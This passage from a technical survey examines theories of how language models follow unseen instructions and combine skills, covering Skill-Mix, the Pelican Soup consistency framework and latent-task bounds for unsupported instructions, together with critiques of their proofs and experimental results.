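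Nayak and Varshney also explain new combinations differently. They assume that a model can combine skill A with skill C if enough texts combine A with B and enough combine B with C. For the limerick request, texts that summarise stories in verse and texts that hide names in verse would be enough to link summarising with hiding names. As the training set grows, such chains eventually connect most skills at about the same time, so the ability to combine them appears suddenly, whereas in Arora and Goyal's theory it improves gradually. But Nayak and Varshney are assuming that a model can combine skills it hasn't seen together, which is what a theory of unseen instructions should explain.

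### Particular combinations can fail

Both the theorem and the simple average concern most sets of skills, so neither guarantees competence at any particular set. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that learning can be uneven. They tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using demonstrations in the prompt. Thirty-eight of the tasks chained simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals.

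Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Accuracy on tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero, no matter how far the overall loss fell. The theory allows such failures if they are a small part of the whole, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse a word.

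### Understanding a text and answering a request

For the limerick request, the theory can support at most the claim that a model would understand the finished poem. It might be able to say who "the tenant" is, for example. Arora and Goyal leave text generation to future work, so their theorems don't imply that the model could write the poem.

The theory also doesn't explain how a model recognises a request. The cloze questions are clearly marked and in simple English, and the model is graded only on its answers, not on whether it would have predicted a question there. Ordinary training text doesn't contain such questions. Arora and Goyal assume that the loss on these questions tracks excess entropy, and so they also assume that the model will respond to them with answers, which is already a simple form of instruction following.

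Lower loss wouldn't make a model answer the tiramisu request. Even a model with the lowest possible loss would usually continue the text with another request, although it might understand the original one perfectly and know every step of the recipe.

### Testing combinations with Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Skill-Mix* by testing only instruction-tuned models. They chose 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each prompt, the model must write a short text about one random topic that illustrates $k$ random skills in at most $k-1$ sentences. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example of it, but includes no example of the combination. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a prompt with four skills.

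GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. An answer got full marks only if it used every skill, stuck to the right topic, was the right length and made sense. The table shows how often the best of three attempts got full marks in 2023.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
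| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name.

Larger models did better on pairs of skills, as the theory would suggest, but with three skills the 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter one. The Llama models also aren't a clean test of the doubling rule. They shared training data, so only one of the two terms in the excess entropy fell as model size increased.

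The steep drop from left to right in the table also differs from what the theory describes. In the theory, every text requires $k$ skills, no matter which of them we look at, whereas in Skill-Mix each added skill makes the task harder, much as each added condition does in the limerick request.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations. In a large public corpus, they put the average frequency of the rarer skills at no more than 0.0144 per sentence and that of the topics at no more than 0.0022, with at most $5\times10^{10}$ sentences in total. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of combinations with six skills that the corpus contains is at most

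$$0.0144^6\times0.0022\times5\times10^{10}\approx0.001.$$

GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of such combinations, so nearly all of its successes must have been on combinations that were not in the corpus. With five skills, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations and the corpus could contain at most 7% of them, so at least two in five successes were on new combinations.

The argument is vulnerable because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. If that data was ten times larger than the public corpus, the limit for five skills would rise to about 70%, and the argument would fail for five skills. The limit for six skills would rise to only 1%, well below 8%. The researchers checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. Even so, the six-skill result is good evidence that a 2023 model could follow instructions to combine skills in new ways. It doesn't separate the effect of pretraining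 from that of later training.

### Learning to combine from a few thousand examples

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that a little fine-tuning can substantially change a model's ability to combine skills, which would be unexpected if that ability depended only on pretraining loss. They fine-tuned two small chat models on 13,957 texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts with more than one skill combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the models on combinations that included skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared in fine-tuning only on their own.

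| Model and fine-tuning | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| One to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

In the single-skill rows, practice with single skills raised Llama's score on them from 46% to 87%, but the model could still hardly combine three. Training on examples of combined skills made it better at combining them, even with skills it had never seen combined and with more skills than any example contained. GPT-4 had written the training texts and might have favoured its own style as a grader, so the team repeated part of the test with Claude 3 Opus as the grader and found the same pattern.

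Zhao and colleagues point out that Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover this result, because it considers only skills that appear in the training mixture and sets of skills no larger than those in the training texts. The models seem to have learned something general about combining skills. Perhaps they learned to attend to every item on a list of demands, which would be more like learning to follow instructions than learning new skills.

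Another result does agree with the theory. For a given failure rate, Theorem 14 gives a stronger guarantee when each text requires more skills, so training on such texts should teach combinations better. Zhao and colleagues compared training Llama on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills and on 8,000 texts that included some with three. Llama's success rate at combining four skills was 1% after training on the first set and 11% after the second.

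Researchers still use the test. In the experiment that *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes, a model with 3 billion parameters learns two difficult skills from separate examples and then has to use both in one text, with GPT-5 as the grader. Other work has extended the question to different kinds of training and prompting. According to *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that practised arithmetic puzzles for a reward also learned to use types of formula that the researchers had withheld. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that showing open models demonstrations of the separate skills could make them worse at the combined task. (A later section discusses controlled tests of unseen combinations.)

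Recent history also suggests that pretraining loss leaves out much of what lets a model do complex tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved a great deal, mainly through training after pretraining and written-out reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

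## Fifth view: following an instruction is continuing a text without contradiction

Arora and Goyal assume that a model will respond to a question with an answer. Chiang and Yogatama try to explain why it would with their Pelican Soup framework, which starts from the observation that people rarely contradict themselves within a paragraph of ordinary text. A model that has learned to avoid contradictions should therefore continue an instruction with a reply that fits it, even if the instruction is new.

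The name comes from a guessing game. A man orders pelican soup in a restaurant, takes a sip and loses his mind, and the players have to find out why by asking yes-or-no questions. Every answer rules out the stories that would contradict it. Players can find the story because they share common sense with the person who knows it. They can then answer any other question about it. In the framework, the story corresponds to a latent task and the answered questions to demonstrations.

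### Assumptions about text

The framework first assumes that people can classify any pair of sentences as contradictory, as one entailing the other (if one is true, the other must be), or as neither. In practice, people often disagree. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five annotators classified each of 225 pairs. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and four of the five agreed on another 68. They were more divided on the remaining 52, yet their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6. The 225 pairs may be unusually difficult, because the researchers chose only pairs that an older dataset had labelled as neither. The framework also needs people to agree only on which pairs are contradictory, but they may not agree on whether a given reply contradicts a given request.

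The central assumption, consistency, is that a paragraph containing two contradictory sentences has zero probability. Real text does contain contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and confirmed by hand that 23 (3.3%) contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. Contradictions within a single paragraph are presumably much rarer, but debates, jokes and dialogues with liars contain many. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge that they ignore noise in the training data. Assuming that contradictions are merely improbable would be more realistic, but the framework would then imply only that a model will usually avoid them.

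The framework also assumes that some words can have many meanings but keep the same one throughout a document. If "she" refers to a person who owns a house, the sentence "she has no property" has zero probability in that document. To predict such text well, a model has to work out what "she" refers to. The meanings of words like "good" vary too, though less freely, so the framework gives each possible meaning a prior probability.

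There is some evidence that next-token prediction teaches models about logical relations between sentences. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that an ideal model's probabilities can be used to determine whether one sentence entails another, if writers follow certain principles of good communication. After "I have two cats", such a writer could add "One is orange" but would avoid "I don't have a cat", which is contradictory, and "I have a cat", which is redundant.

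*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then tested this on real models. The probabilities distinguished entailment from other relations better than chance, and more so in models that predicted text better. But on most of the datasets, entailed sentences were more probable instead of less probable as predicted, probably because people repeat themselves. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, whereas writers who always avoid redundancy should produce such sentences less than 0.01% of the time. So models do learn some of the relations that the framework needs, but a plausible assumption about writers can be wrong enough to reverse a prediction.

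### When a reply is acceptable

Let $u$ be an instruction, $x$ an input, $y$ a reply and $Y$ the set of acceptable replies. Chiang and Yogatama define a task by the rule

$$y\in Y\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u\wedge x\wedge y\ \text{contains no contradiction},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Suppose the input is "Ann has three apples and buys four. How many does she have?" The reply "eight" contradicts the input, given the rules of arithmetic, and "seven" does not. The definition is only for tasks with a settled standard of correctness. It treats a dull limerick that meets every condition as no worse than a funny one.

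This definition handles new combinations of conditions well. In the running example, a reply that names the sender conflicts with one part of the instruction, and a reply in six lines conflicts with another. All the conditions apply to the same text, and breaking any one of them makes the reply unacceptable, whether or not anyone has combined them before.

Chiang and Yogatama show in two steps that an ideal model follows instructions. They call a model perfect if everything it generates satisfies their assumptions about text. Given an instruction and an input, a perfect model therefore produces only replies consistent with both, and such replies are acceptable by definition. The result applies to zero-shot instructions, which come without demonstrations, and Chiang and Yogatama describe it as trivial.

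Strictly speaking, the proof needs a stronger assumption than the one they state, which compares only two sentences at a time. Suppose Anna Bell signed the letter and the limerick begins "A tenant named Anna Bell". This line contradicts neither the letter nor the instruction, which never mentions her. The contradiction appears only when we take all three together. We can easily repair the proof by assuming that no paragraph contains a contradictory set of sentences, however large, and treating the prompt and the reply as one paragraph.

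A bigger problem with the idea of a perfect model is that a model could have the lowest possible loss and still contradict an instruction that has zero probability in pretraining. If we call a model perfect, we assume that it already generalises consistency to unseen instructions, which is most of what needs explaining. Chiang and Yogatama accept that real models are unlikely to be perfect, because the training data may not cover every case and models may not generalise perfectly from the cases it does cover.

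### Replies that ignore the request

The definition also fails to exclude irrelevant replies. If a user types "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and the model continues with "Give me a recipe for cake", the text contains no contradiction, so the second request counts as an acceptable reply to the first.

It isn't obvious that anything can contradict a request. Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true, but a command seems to be neither true nor false. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas, 2010) explains that this makes it puzzling how one command can follow from another, although people reason with commands all the time. To apply the definition, we have to turn the request into a statement, such as "The next text is a recipe for tiramisu", which a request for cake does contradict.

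But this reading conflicts with the assumption that text is consistent. In the invented training text from earlier, another request follows the tiramisu request 90% of the time. If the request meant that a recipe comes next, all of those lists of requests would contradict themselves and should have zero probability. Unanswered forum questions and refusals would be contradictions too. So either a request implies that an answer follows, in which case real text violates the consistency assumption, or it doesn't, in which case a perfect model can continue the text without answering.

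One solution is to let the meaning of a request depend on the document. A request on a cookery forum might imply that a recipe follows, while the same request in a list of requests would not. This fits the idea that expressions can have different meanings in different documents. However, the model then has to infer from the prompt which meaning applies, and that depends on how common each kind of document is. The framework therefore leads to much the same prediction as the latent-task view when a base model is given only a request, which is that the model will probably continue the list of requests.

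Requiring replies to be relevant as well as consistent might help, since speakers should offer relevant information under the principles of communication that Merrill and colleagues use. But people who compile lists of requests aren't trying to answer them, so a model would still need to detect when the text is a conversation.

Chiang and Yogatama's earlier paper, *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework* (2024), used a stricter definition, in which an input belongs to a class if the instruction, the input and common sense together entail the class's description. For example, "I would recommend this movie" entails "I like the movie", because people recommend only what they like. This definition rules out irrelevant answers, because nothing entails them. But it works only for classification. No letter entails one particular limerick, so a theory of open-ended requests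 has to allow many different replies, though fewer than the newer definition allows.

### Building new instructions from known concepts

To explain how a model could handle instructions that it has never seen, Chiang and Yogatama add an assumption about meaning. It has three parts:

- There is a finite set of basic "atom concepts".
- A knowledge base contains logical rules that connect these concepts, such as "if something moved, its position changed".
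- A function translates every sentence into a logical formula made of atom concepts, so that two formulas contradict each other, given the rules, exactly when people would judge that the sentences do. The same holds for entailment.

If this is right, a finite program can in principle follow any instruction by translating the prompt into formulas and reasoning with the rules. In the running example, it would need rules such as "the person who signs a letter is its sender" and "using someone's name in a poem names that person". It could then derive from these rules that "A tenant named Anna Bell" breaks the instruction, even if no training document had combined the two. Chiang and Yogatama regard atom concepts as a version of the skills in Arora and Goyal's theory.

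The assumption implies that a suitable program exists, but not that a model will learn it in training. Chiang and Yogatama say only that a model could perform unseen tasks if it learned the program. They also argue that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn how concepts relate and recommend developing better training methods.

A short program may also take too long to run. For example, no known method can quickly determine whether an arbitrary formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is contradictory. A model with a fixed amount of computation per token would have to rely on shortcuts or write out its reasoning.

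### What demonstrations can teach

The framework also covers learning from demonstrations. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "foo" or "bar". The model has to infer that "foo" means "I like the movie" and "bar" means "I dislike the movie". Let $m^*$ be this correct pair of meanings and $p(m^*)$ its prior probability. For $N$ demonstrations with inputs $x_n$, labels $r_n$ and a delimiter $d$ after each label, Chiang and Yogatama prove that the average loss on the labels is at most

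$$\frac1N\ln\frac1{p(m^*)}+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac1{p(r_n,d\mid x_n,m^*,S_{n-1})}+\ln\frac{p(x_n\mid S_{n-1})}{p(x_n\mid m^*,S_{n-1})}\right],$$

where $S_{n-1}$ stands for all the earlier demonstrations.

The first term is the extra loss from having to discover what the labels mean. If the right meanings have a prior of one in a million, this loss is $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$ for the whole prompt. It averages 0.69 per label over 20 demonstrations, about the same as the loss from guessing between two labels, and only 0.07 over 200. An unnatural choice of labels, such as "positive" for bad reviews, has a lower prior, so the model may need more demonstrations.

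The last term compares how predictable the inputs are with and without knowledge of the labels' meanings. On average, it can't increase the bound if the inputs come from the distribution the model assigns to them under $m^*$ and the demonstrations are independent given those meanings.

The middle term is the loss that remains even when the model knows what the labels mean. Chiang and Yogatama state that it is zero because a wrong label would be a contradiction. But ruling out wrong labels doesn't make the term zero, since the model might continue with something that isn't a label at all, which is the same problem as the ignored request. If a label follows only 80% of the time, the term contributes $\ln(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ per demonstration, and adding demonstrations doesn't remove it.

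The 2024 version of the framework states that the term disappears only if the model has to output a label. An appendix to the newer paper also relies on this restriction. The earlier version alternatively treats documents in which a label always follows as a separate kind of document. The middle term is then zero, but the model must also infer that it is reading such a document. If one document in a thousand is of this kind, the total rises by about 6.9, which again matters less as $N$ grows. Instruction tuning makes such documents more common in the training data, and Chiang and Yogatama suggest that this is why it helps. A bare instruction has no demonstrations to spread the increase over.

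Unlike Hahn and Goyal's bound, this one doesn't require a particular grammar, but difficult reasoning may add to the loss for every demonstration instead of only once. Chiang and Yogatama assume that some training documents are arguments with a few steps left out. If writers omit each step independently with a probability of 1 in 4, the probability that they omit three in a row is 1 in 64. A model trained on such text would usually write out the steps before giving an answer.

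In their 2024 paper, Chiang and Yogatama tested whether models can learn to skip steps that their training text usually shows. They trained transformers of four sizes on digit-by-digit additions with some steps missing, then asked for the final sum straight away. When each step had a 30% chance of being missing, three of the four sizes could reach perfect accuracy on five-digit numbers, but only the largest could on six-digit numbers.

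### Calcutec, an artificial language

Chiang and Yogatama created a language called Calcutec to test learning from demonstrations. It has 100 symbols for basic concepts and 500 rules of the form "A and B imply C". Each document contains 16 paragraphs, and each paragraph is a chain of reasoning with some steps missing. Four extra symbols work like pronouns such as "she". Within a document, a pronoun replaces two of the ordinary symbols, so a reader has to work out what it stands for.

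The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on this text and tested it on classification. In each test, two of the stand-in words served as labels, and each stood for one, two or three symbols. The model had to infer which label followed from a set of input symbols. The table shows its accuracy with four demonstrations; guessing would give 50%.

| Symbols per label | Common labels, answer only | Common labels, with reasoning | Rare labels, answer only | Rare labels, with reasoning |
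|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57.1% | 91.7% | 55.6% | 92.0% |
| Two | 53.5% | 76.3% | 51.1% | 77.1% |
| Three | 53.0% | 73.0% | 51.7% | 73.4% |

Without reasoning steps, the model was barely better than guessing, although it improved with more demonstrations. Including the steps helped a great deal, perhaps because they made the prompt more like the training text. With only two demonstrations, though, accuracy was between 47% and 60% even with reasoning. Another table gives figures two to seven points lower for common labels with reasoning, but the overall pattern is the same.

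The most relevant result concerns pairs of symbols that no stand-in word had stood for during training. The model did about as well on these pairs as on familiar ones. It also learned stand-in words for three symbols, although no word had stood for that many in training. This supports the claim that networks can recombine concepts, at least in a small world with very regular rules.

But Calcutec is a poor test of the framework's main idea. The language has no word for "not", and its rules can all be true at once, so its sentences can't contradict each other. Chiang and Yogatama also didn't train a comparison model on inconsistent text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model learned to classify because its training text was consistent, and it doesn't involve instructions.

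### Learning arithmetic from intermediate steps

A second experiment comes closer to unseen instructions, because its prompts contain no demonstrations. Chiang and Yogatama trained small transformers to add and multiply five numbers from 0 to 15. Results wrap around at 16, so 10 + 8 gives 2. In each training example, the five starting numbers were either all between 0 and 9 or all between 6 and 15. The unseen test problems mixed numbers from 0 to 5 with numbers from 10 to 15, as in "2 + 10 + 4 * 11 * 6 =".

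| Training text | Familiar mixtures of numbers | Unseen mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Final results only | 99.3% | 49.7% |
| Intermediate steps | 97.5% | 75.3% |

These are averages over five training runs. Chiang and Yogatama conclude that the steps taught the models how the numbers relate, which helped them with new mixtures. But some of the gain of about 26 points has a simpler explanation. Intermediate results can be large even when the starting numbers are small. One of the paper's training examples uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and still contains the step "2 + 12 = 14". The models trained on steps had therefore seen small and large numbers together, while the other models had not seen such pairs on the left of an equals sign. To separate the two explanations, one would have to remove the steps that mix small and large numbers from the training text.

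The experiment also doesn't test whether a model recognises a request. The models were trained only to calculate, because a result follows every equals sign in their training text, whereas a request for a recipe on the web isn't always followed by a recipe.

### Using "he" and "she" as labels

Chiang and Yogatama also tested a real base model, GPT2-Large. If models learn from demonstrations by inferring what flexible words refer to, pronouns should make good labels, because people constantly use them to refer to different things. Each prompt contained texts in quotation marks, each followed by "he thought" for one class or "she thought" for the other.

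They compared the results with figures from *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), but they copied the figures for prompts without demonstrations and swapped two of the datasets. The table instead uses the figures that Min and colleagues report for 16 demonstrations.

| Labels | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | Film reviews (MR) | Subjective or objective (Subj) |
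|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrases, such as "It was great" | 58.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% | 53.7% |
| "foo" and "bar" | 51.7% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 57.1% |
| "he" and "she" | 65.3% | 62.9% | 56.7% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary phrases, reverse scoring | 85.0% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 60.5% |

The correct figures are better for the pronouns than Chiang and Yogatama claimed. Pronouns beat ordinary labels on all four datasets, though only barely on MR. Most of these accuracies are still low, since guessing would give about 50%. Reverse scoring, which measures how probable the text is after each label, works far better on the three sets of reviews. GPT2-Large evidently had information about these reviews that neither pronouns nor ordinary labels revealed.

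Chiang and Yogatama present the result as evidence against the finding in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) that the ability to learn arbitrary labels emerges mainly in large models. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Jerry Wei and colleagues also report that small models beat chance with the labels "foo" and "bar" on several datasets, including SST-2 and Subj.

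It is also unclear why the pronouns worked. Chiang and Yogatama suggest that "foo" and "bar" do worse because they are rare, but in Calcutec the rarer labels did about as well as the common ones, though each rare label still had a 5% share. The pronoun prompts used a different sentence pattern, and "he thought" is a natural phrase after a quotation in fiction, so the wording may have helped as much as the pronouns' flexible meaning. Chiang and Yogatama describe their finding as a correlation and say that establishing a cause would take further studies.

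## What happens when prompts are unlike the training text

All five views start from a model that predicts its training text well, but the training loss doesn't determine how that model responds to a prompt that would never appear in the text. Xie and colleagues allow for unnatural prompts by adding error terms to each demonstration, but they assume that every prompt was possible in pretraining. Tong and colleagues drop that assumption for the instruction and, separately, for the task. Their results are encouraging when a prompt includes many worked examples, but offer little when it includes none.

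### Instructions never paired with the task

Tong and colleagues use the latent-task model and call an instruction $i$ unsupported for the intended task $t^*$ if pretraining never pairs the two, so that $p(i\mid t^*)=0$. The words may still be common and the user's meaning clear. For example, "Please revert with the numbers" is unsupported for drafting a reply if "revert" always means "undo" in the training text. This is an idealisation, since "revert" can mean "reply" in Indian English, which is common on the web, and a large model has probably seen that use. Private names are a more realistic case. A company might call its ticket-routing service "Atlas", after an unrelated open-source project, and put that label in every record.

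The latent-task model cannot identify the right task if that task gives any part of the prompt zero probability. The posterior is proportional to a product of probabilities, so a single zero rules the task out, no matter how many demonstrations support it. If no task in pretraining ever produces the instruction, the product is zero for every task and the posterior is undefined.

But if another task does produce the instruction, as "undo" produces "revert", Bayes' rule can give a definite but wrong answer. If the "undo" task gives even a tiny probability to emails followed by replies, as the paper's conditions on the evidence require, the ideal predictor rules out replying, however many replies the user shows it. Tong and colleagues treat the answer as undetermined in both cases and replace the zero with a finite value. In the "revert" case, the ideal predictor already gives an answer, and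 this value overrides it.

The substitution makes more sense for a real network, which learns from a finite sample and can't distinguish an impossible pairing from a very rare one. The paper similarly points out that a possible pairing can be so rare that the model never learns it.

### Shared, varying and corrupted instructions

The effect of an odd instruction depends on how often the prompt introduces a new one. The paper distinguishes seven formats:

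| Instructions in the prompt | Familiar wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| One, stated once | "Classify ticket priority" | "revert" for "reply" |
| One, copied into every example | "task: sentiment" | "operation: Atlas" |
| A different one in each example | "sentiment", then "tone" | "triage_acme", then "route_7G" |
| One familiar wording with a few typos | – | "sentimnet" among correct copies |

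The first two rows work the same way because the theory counts a copied instruction only once. Someone who pastes the same label into fifty records has made one choice, so the copies are one piece of evidence about the task.

This is an assumption about how people write prompts, and a network might count copies differently. Tong and colleagues tested this on small transformers. Their demonstrations revealed nothing about the task, because each one mapped (0, 0) to 0, which fits addition, subtraction and multiplication equally well. When the training prompts contained both copied and independently chosen instructions, the models distinguished between the two. Their preference for a task grew with the number of distinct instructions, while extra copies had no detectable effect. However, each distinct instruction shifted the log odds between two tasks by only about 0.0003, compared with about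 2.6 for an ideal predictor.

### Why demonstrations can outweigh one odd instruction

When a prompt $z$ contains one shared instruction $i$, $N$ demonstrations and a new input $x$, the instruction multiplies the odds of a wrong task $t$ against the right task $t^*$ by a single factor, $p(i\mid t)/p(i\mid t^*)$, as in the earlier formula for the posterior. The demonstrations together multiply those odds by a factor that shrinks roughly like $e^{-\kappa_t N}$, where $\kappa_t$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of demonstrations that the two tasks produce.

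Theorem 3.2 applies this to familiar instructions. With $M$ for the actual model and $y$ for a possible answer, it states that for all sufficiently large $N$,

$$\big|M(y\mid z)-p(y\mid x,t^*)\big|\le \beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M.$$

$\alpha$ is half the smallest $\kappa_t$, so the wrong task that is hardest to tell apart from the right one determines the rate. The constant $\beta$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $N$. The last term, $\varepsilon_M$, is the largest gap between the actual model and the ideal predictor on any supported prompt.

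Theorem 3.3 covers a single unsupported instruction, whether the prompt states it once or repeats it. The factor $p(i\mid t)/p(i\mid t^*)$ would require dividing by zero, so the theorem replaces it with a finite number. The bound keeps the same $\alpha$ but has a larger $\beta$ and a different model error. Suppose "revert" favours undoing over replying by a million to one, and each demonstration, an email with its reply, favours replying by ten to one. The two tasks are equally favoured after six demonstrations, and replying is favoured by 1,000 to 1 after nine. If "revert" instead favoured undoing by a billion to one, the user would need only three more demonstrations to reach the same odds.

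The rate $\alpha$ depends heavily on which demonstrations the user picks. In one experiment, each prompt paired countries with sports, and the model had to name the sport for another country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which identified the rule, while others used sports that fitted several rules. With eight demonstrations, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B got 55.9% right with the distinctive examples and 16.4% with the ambiguous ones. Going from two to eight demonstrations raised accuracy by 38 percentage points with distinctive examples, but by only 4 with ambiguous ones.

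A second task, which paired companies with people such as their founders, fits the theory less well. Examples that identified the task again did better, but the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B fell from 94.0% with two such examples to 84.5% with eight. More evidence for the right task shouldn't reduce accuracy if the model behaves like the ideal predictor.

### The missing value is an assumption

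The training text can't supply the finite number in Theorem 3.3. Tong and colleagues obtain it by extending the theory's formula smoothly from familiar instructions to the odd one. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, so one can draw a straight line from the embeddings of "please reply" to those of "please revert". At the familiar end, the score

$$r_t(i)=\ln\frac{p(i\mid t)}{p(i\mid t^*)}$$

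has its ordinary meaning. The theory assumes that the score is analytic along the line, which means that its behaviour near one point determines its values further along. The paper proves that a transformer built from standard smooth components can provide such a score. Any other finite value would give the same rate $\alpha$, so the smoothness assumption serves only to estimate how much the odd instruction costs.

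Smoothness doesn't tell us what a trained model will do. The paper illustrates this with a function that is zero at every familiar instruction and one at the odd instruction. Adding a large multiple of it to one of a model's outputs leaves all the familiar predictions unchanged, but can make the model give almost any answer to the odd instruction. The altered model is just as smooth and has the same training loss. (A particular transformer may be unable to represent this function exactly.)

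The theorem therefore has a separate error term for the distance between the actual model and the smooth reference predictor. To see how large this term might be, the team trained five small transformers on arithmetic tasks where they could calculate the reference exactly. The table gives the largest difference in the probability of any answer along the line, averaged over the five models. Distances from a familiar instruction are in units of the typical distance between two familiar instructions.

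| Distance of the odd instruction | 1 demonstration | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

The models varied a lot, so the small changes between columns may mean little. But when an odd instruction was as far from a familiar one as familiar instructions are from each other, the gap was still about 0.46 after 64 demonstrations. The exponential term in the theorem may be negligible by then, but an error bound of 0.46 guarantees little. Nobody can measure this gap for large language models because the reference can't be calculated.

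Even familiar instructions present a version of this problem. The paper shows that the model's error on a particular supported prompt is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{2q}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average excess loss and $q$ is the probability of that prompt in pretraining. For a prompt with a probability of one in a million, an excess loss of 0.01 gives a bound of about 71, which is useless because probabilities differ by at most 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the excess loss would have to be below $2\times10^{-8}$.

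Small networks also learn from demonstrations more slowly than the ideal predictor. In another arithmetic experiment, on average only a quarter of the demonstrations helped distinguish the tasks. After 64 demonstrations, the ideal predictor gave wrong tasks a total probability of about $10^{-8}$, while the trained transformers still had an error of 4.8%.

Both theorems also require demonstrations. They apply only once $N$ is large enough, and neither specifies how large. If someone types only "please revert with the numbers", no evidence accumulates to outweigh the unusual wording. The same is true of the bare limerick request, so the theorems can't explain how a model follows it.

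### Why varying instructions can win

A prompt that introduces a new unusual label with every example adds evidence for both the right task and a wrong one. If each example favours the right task by ten to one and each new label favours the wrong task by three to one, the odds of the right task over the wrong one still grow by a factor of about 3.3 with each example. If each label instead favours the wrong task by twenty to one, the odds of the wrong task double with each example and grow by a factor of about 1,000 after ten.

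Tong and colleagues prove that the reference predictor converges on the right task if the average pressure from the labels stays below the evidence from the examples. They also prove that if there are only two tasks and the pressure is greater than the evidence, it becomes certain of the wrong one. Adding examples is therefore not guaranteed to help. Familiar paraphrases don't have this problem, because each one tends to provide further evidence for the right task.

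Typos are an intermediate case. If each example adds one unit of evidence and a typo removes at most four, the bound guarantees convergence as long as fewer than a quarter of the examples contain a typo.

To test the difference between consistent and varying instructions, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B-A22B an addition problem whose answer was 1345. The prompts contained between 1 and 50 solved additions, written in one of three ways:

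- with the usual plus sign;
- with a multiplication sign throughout;
- with a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random for each example.

With plus signs, the probability the model gave each correct digit stayed high and stable as the number of examples grew. With multiplication signs, the probabilities fluctuated at first, then settled as the model inferred that the sign meant addition. With mixed signs, they still fluctuated after many examples.

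This pattern fits the theory, but the test used a single problem, and the mixed prompts contained only three signs, each repeated many times. The theory predicts continued trouble only if each random choice of sign adds its own penalty. If repeats of a sign count only once, the total penalty is fixed and enough examples should overcome it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the signs were unsupported. Their figures label the models as instruction-tuned, so the models' ability to adapt to a wrong but consistent sign may come partly from later training.

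### Completing a missing task in familiar steps

A task missing from pretraining has a prior of zero, so no demonstration can give it a positive posterior. Tong and colleagues get around this by having someone supply a plan that divides the task into $K$ steps, each a task that did occur in pretraining. The model therefore never has to identify the whole task. The prompt contains $N$ complete examples with all their intermediate results. At each step, the model receives the instruction for that step, the matching part of every example and the latest result.

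Theorem 4.2 applies the earlier bound to each step, with $\varepsilon_k$ for the model error at step $k$, and adds up the results:

$$\text{total error}\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\varepsilon_k+\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}\big).$$

If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of error, the total chance of error is at most 10%, but a single step with a 40% chance of error could make the result wrong even if the other nine were perfect. Splitting a task helps if it makes the steps easier to recognise, but each extra step adds a chance of error.

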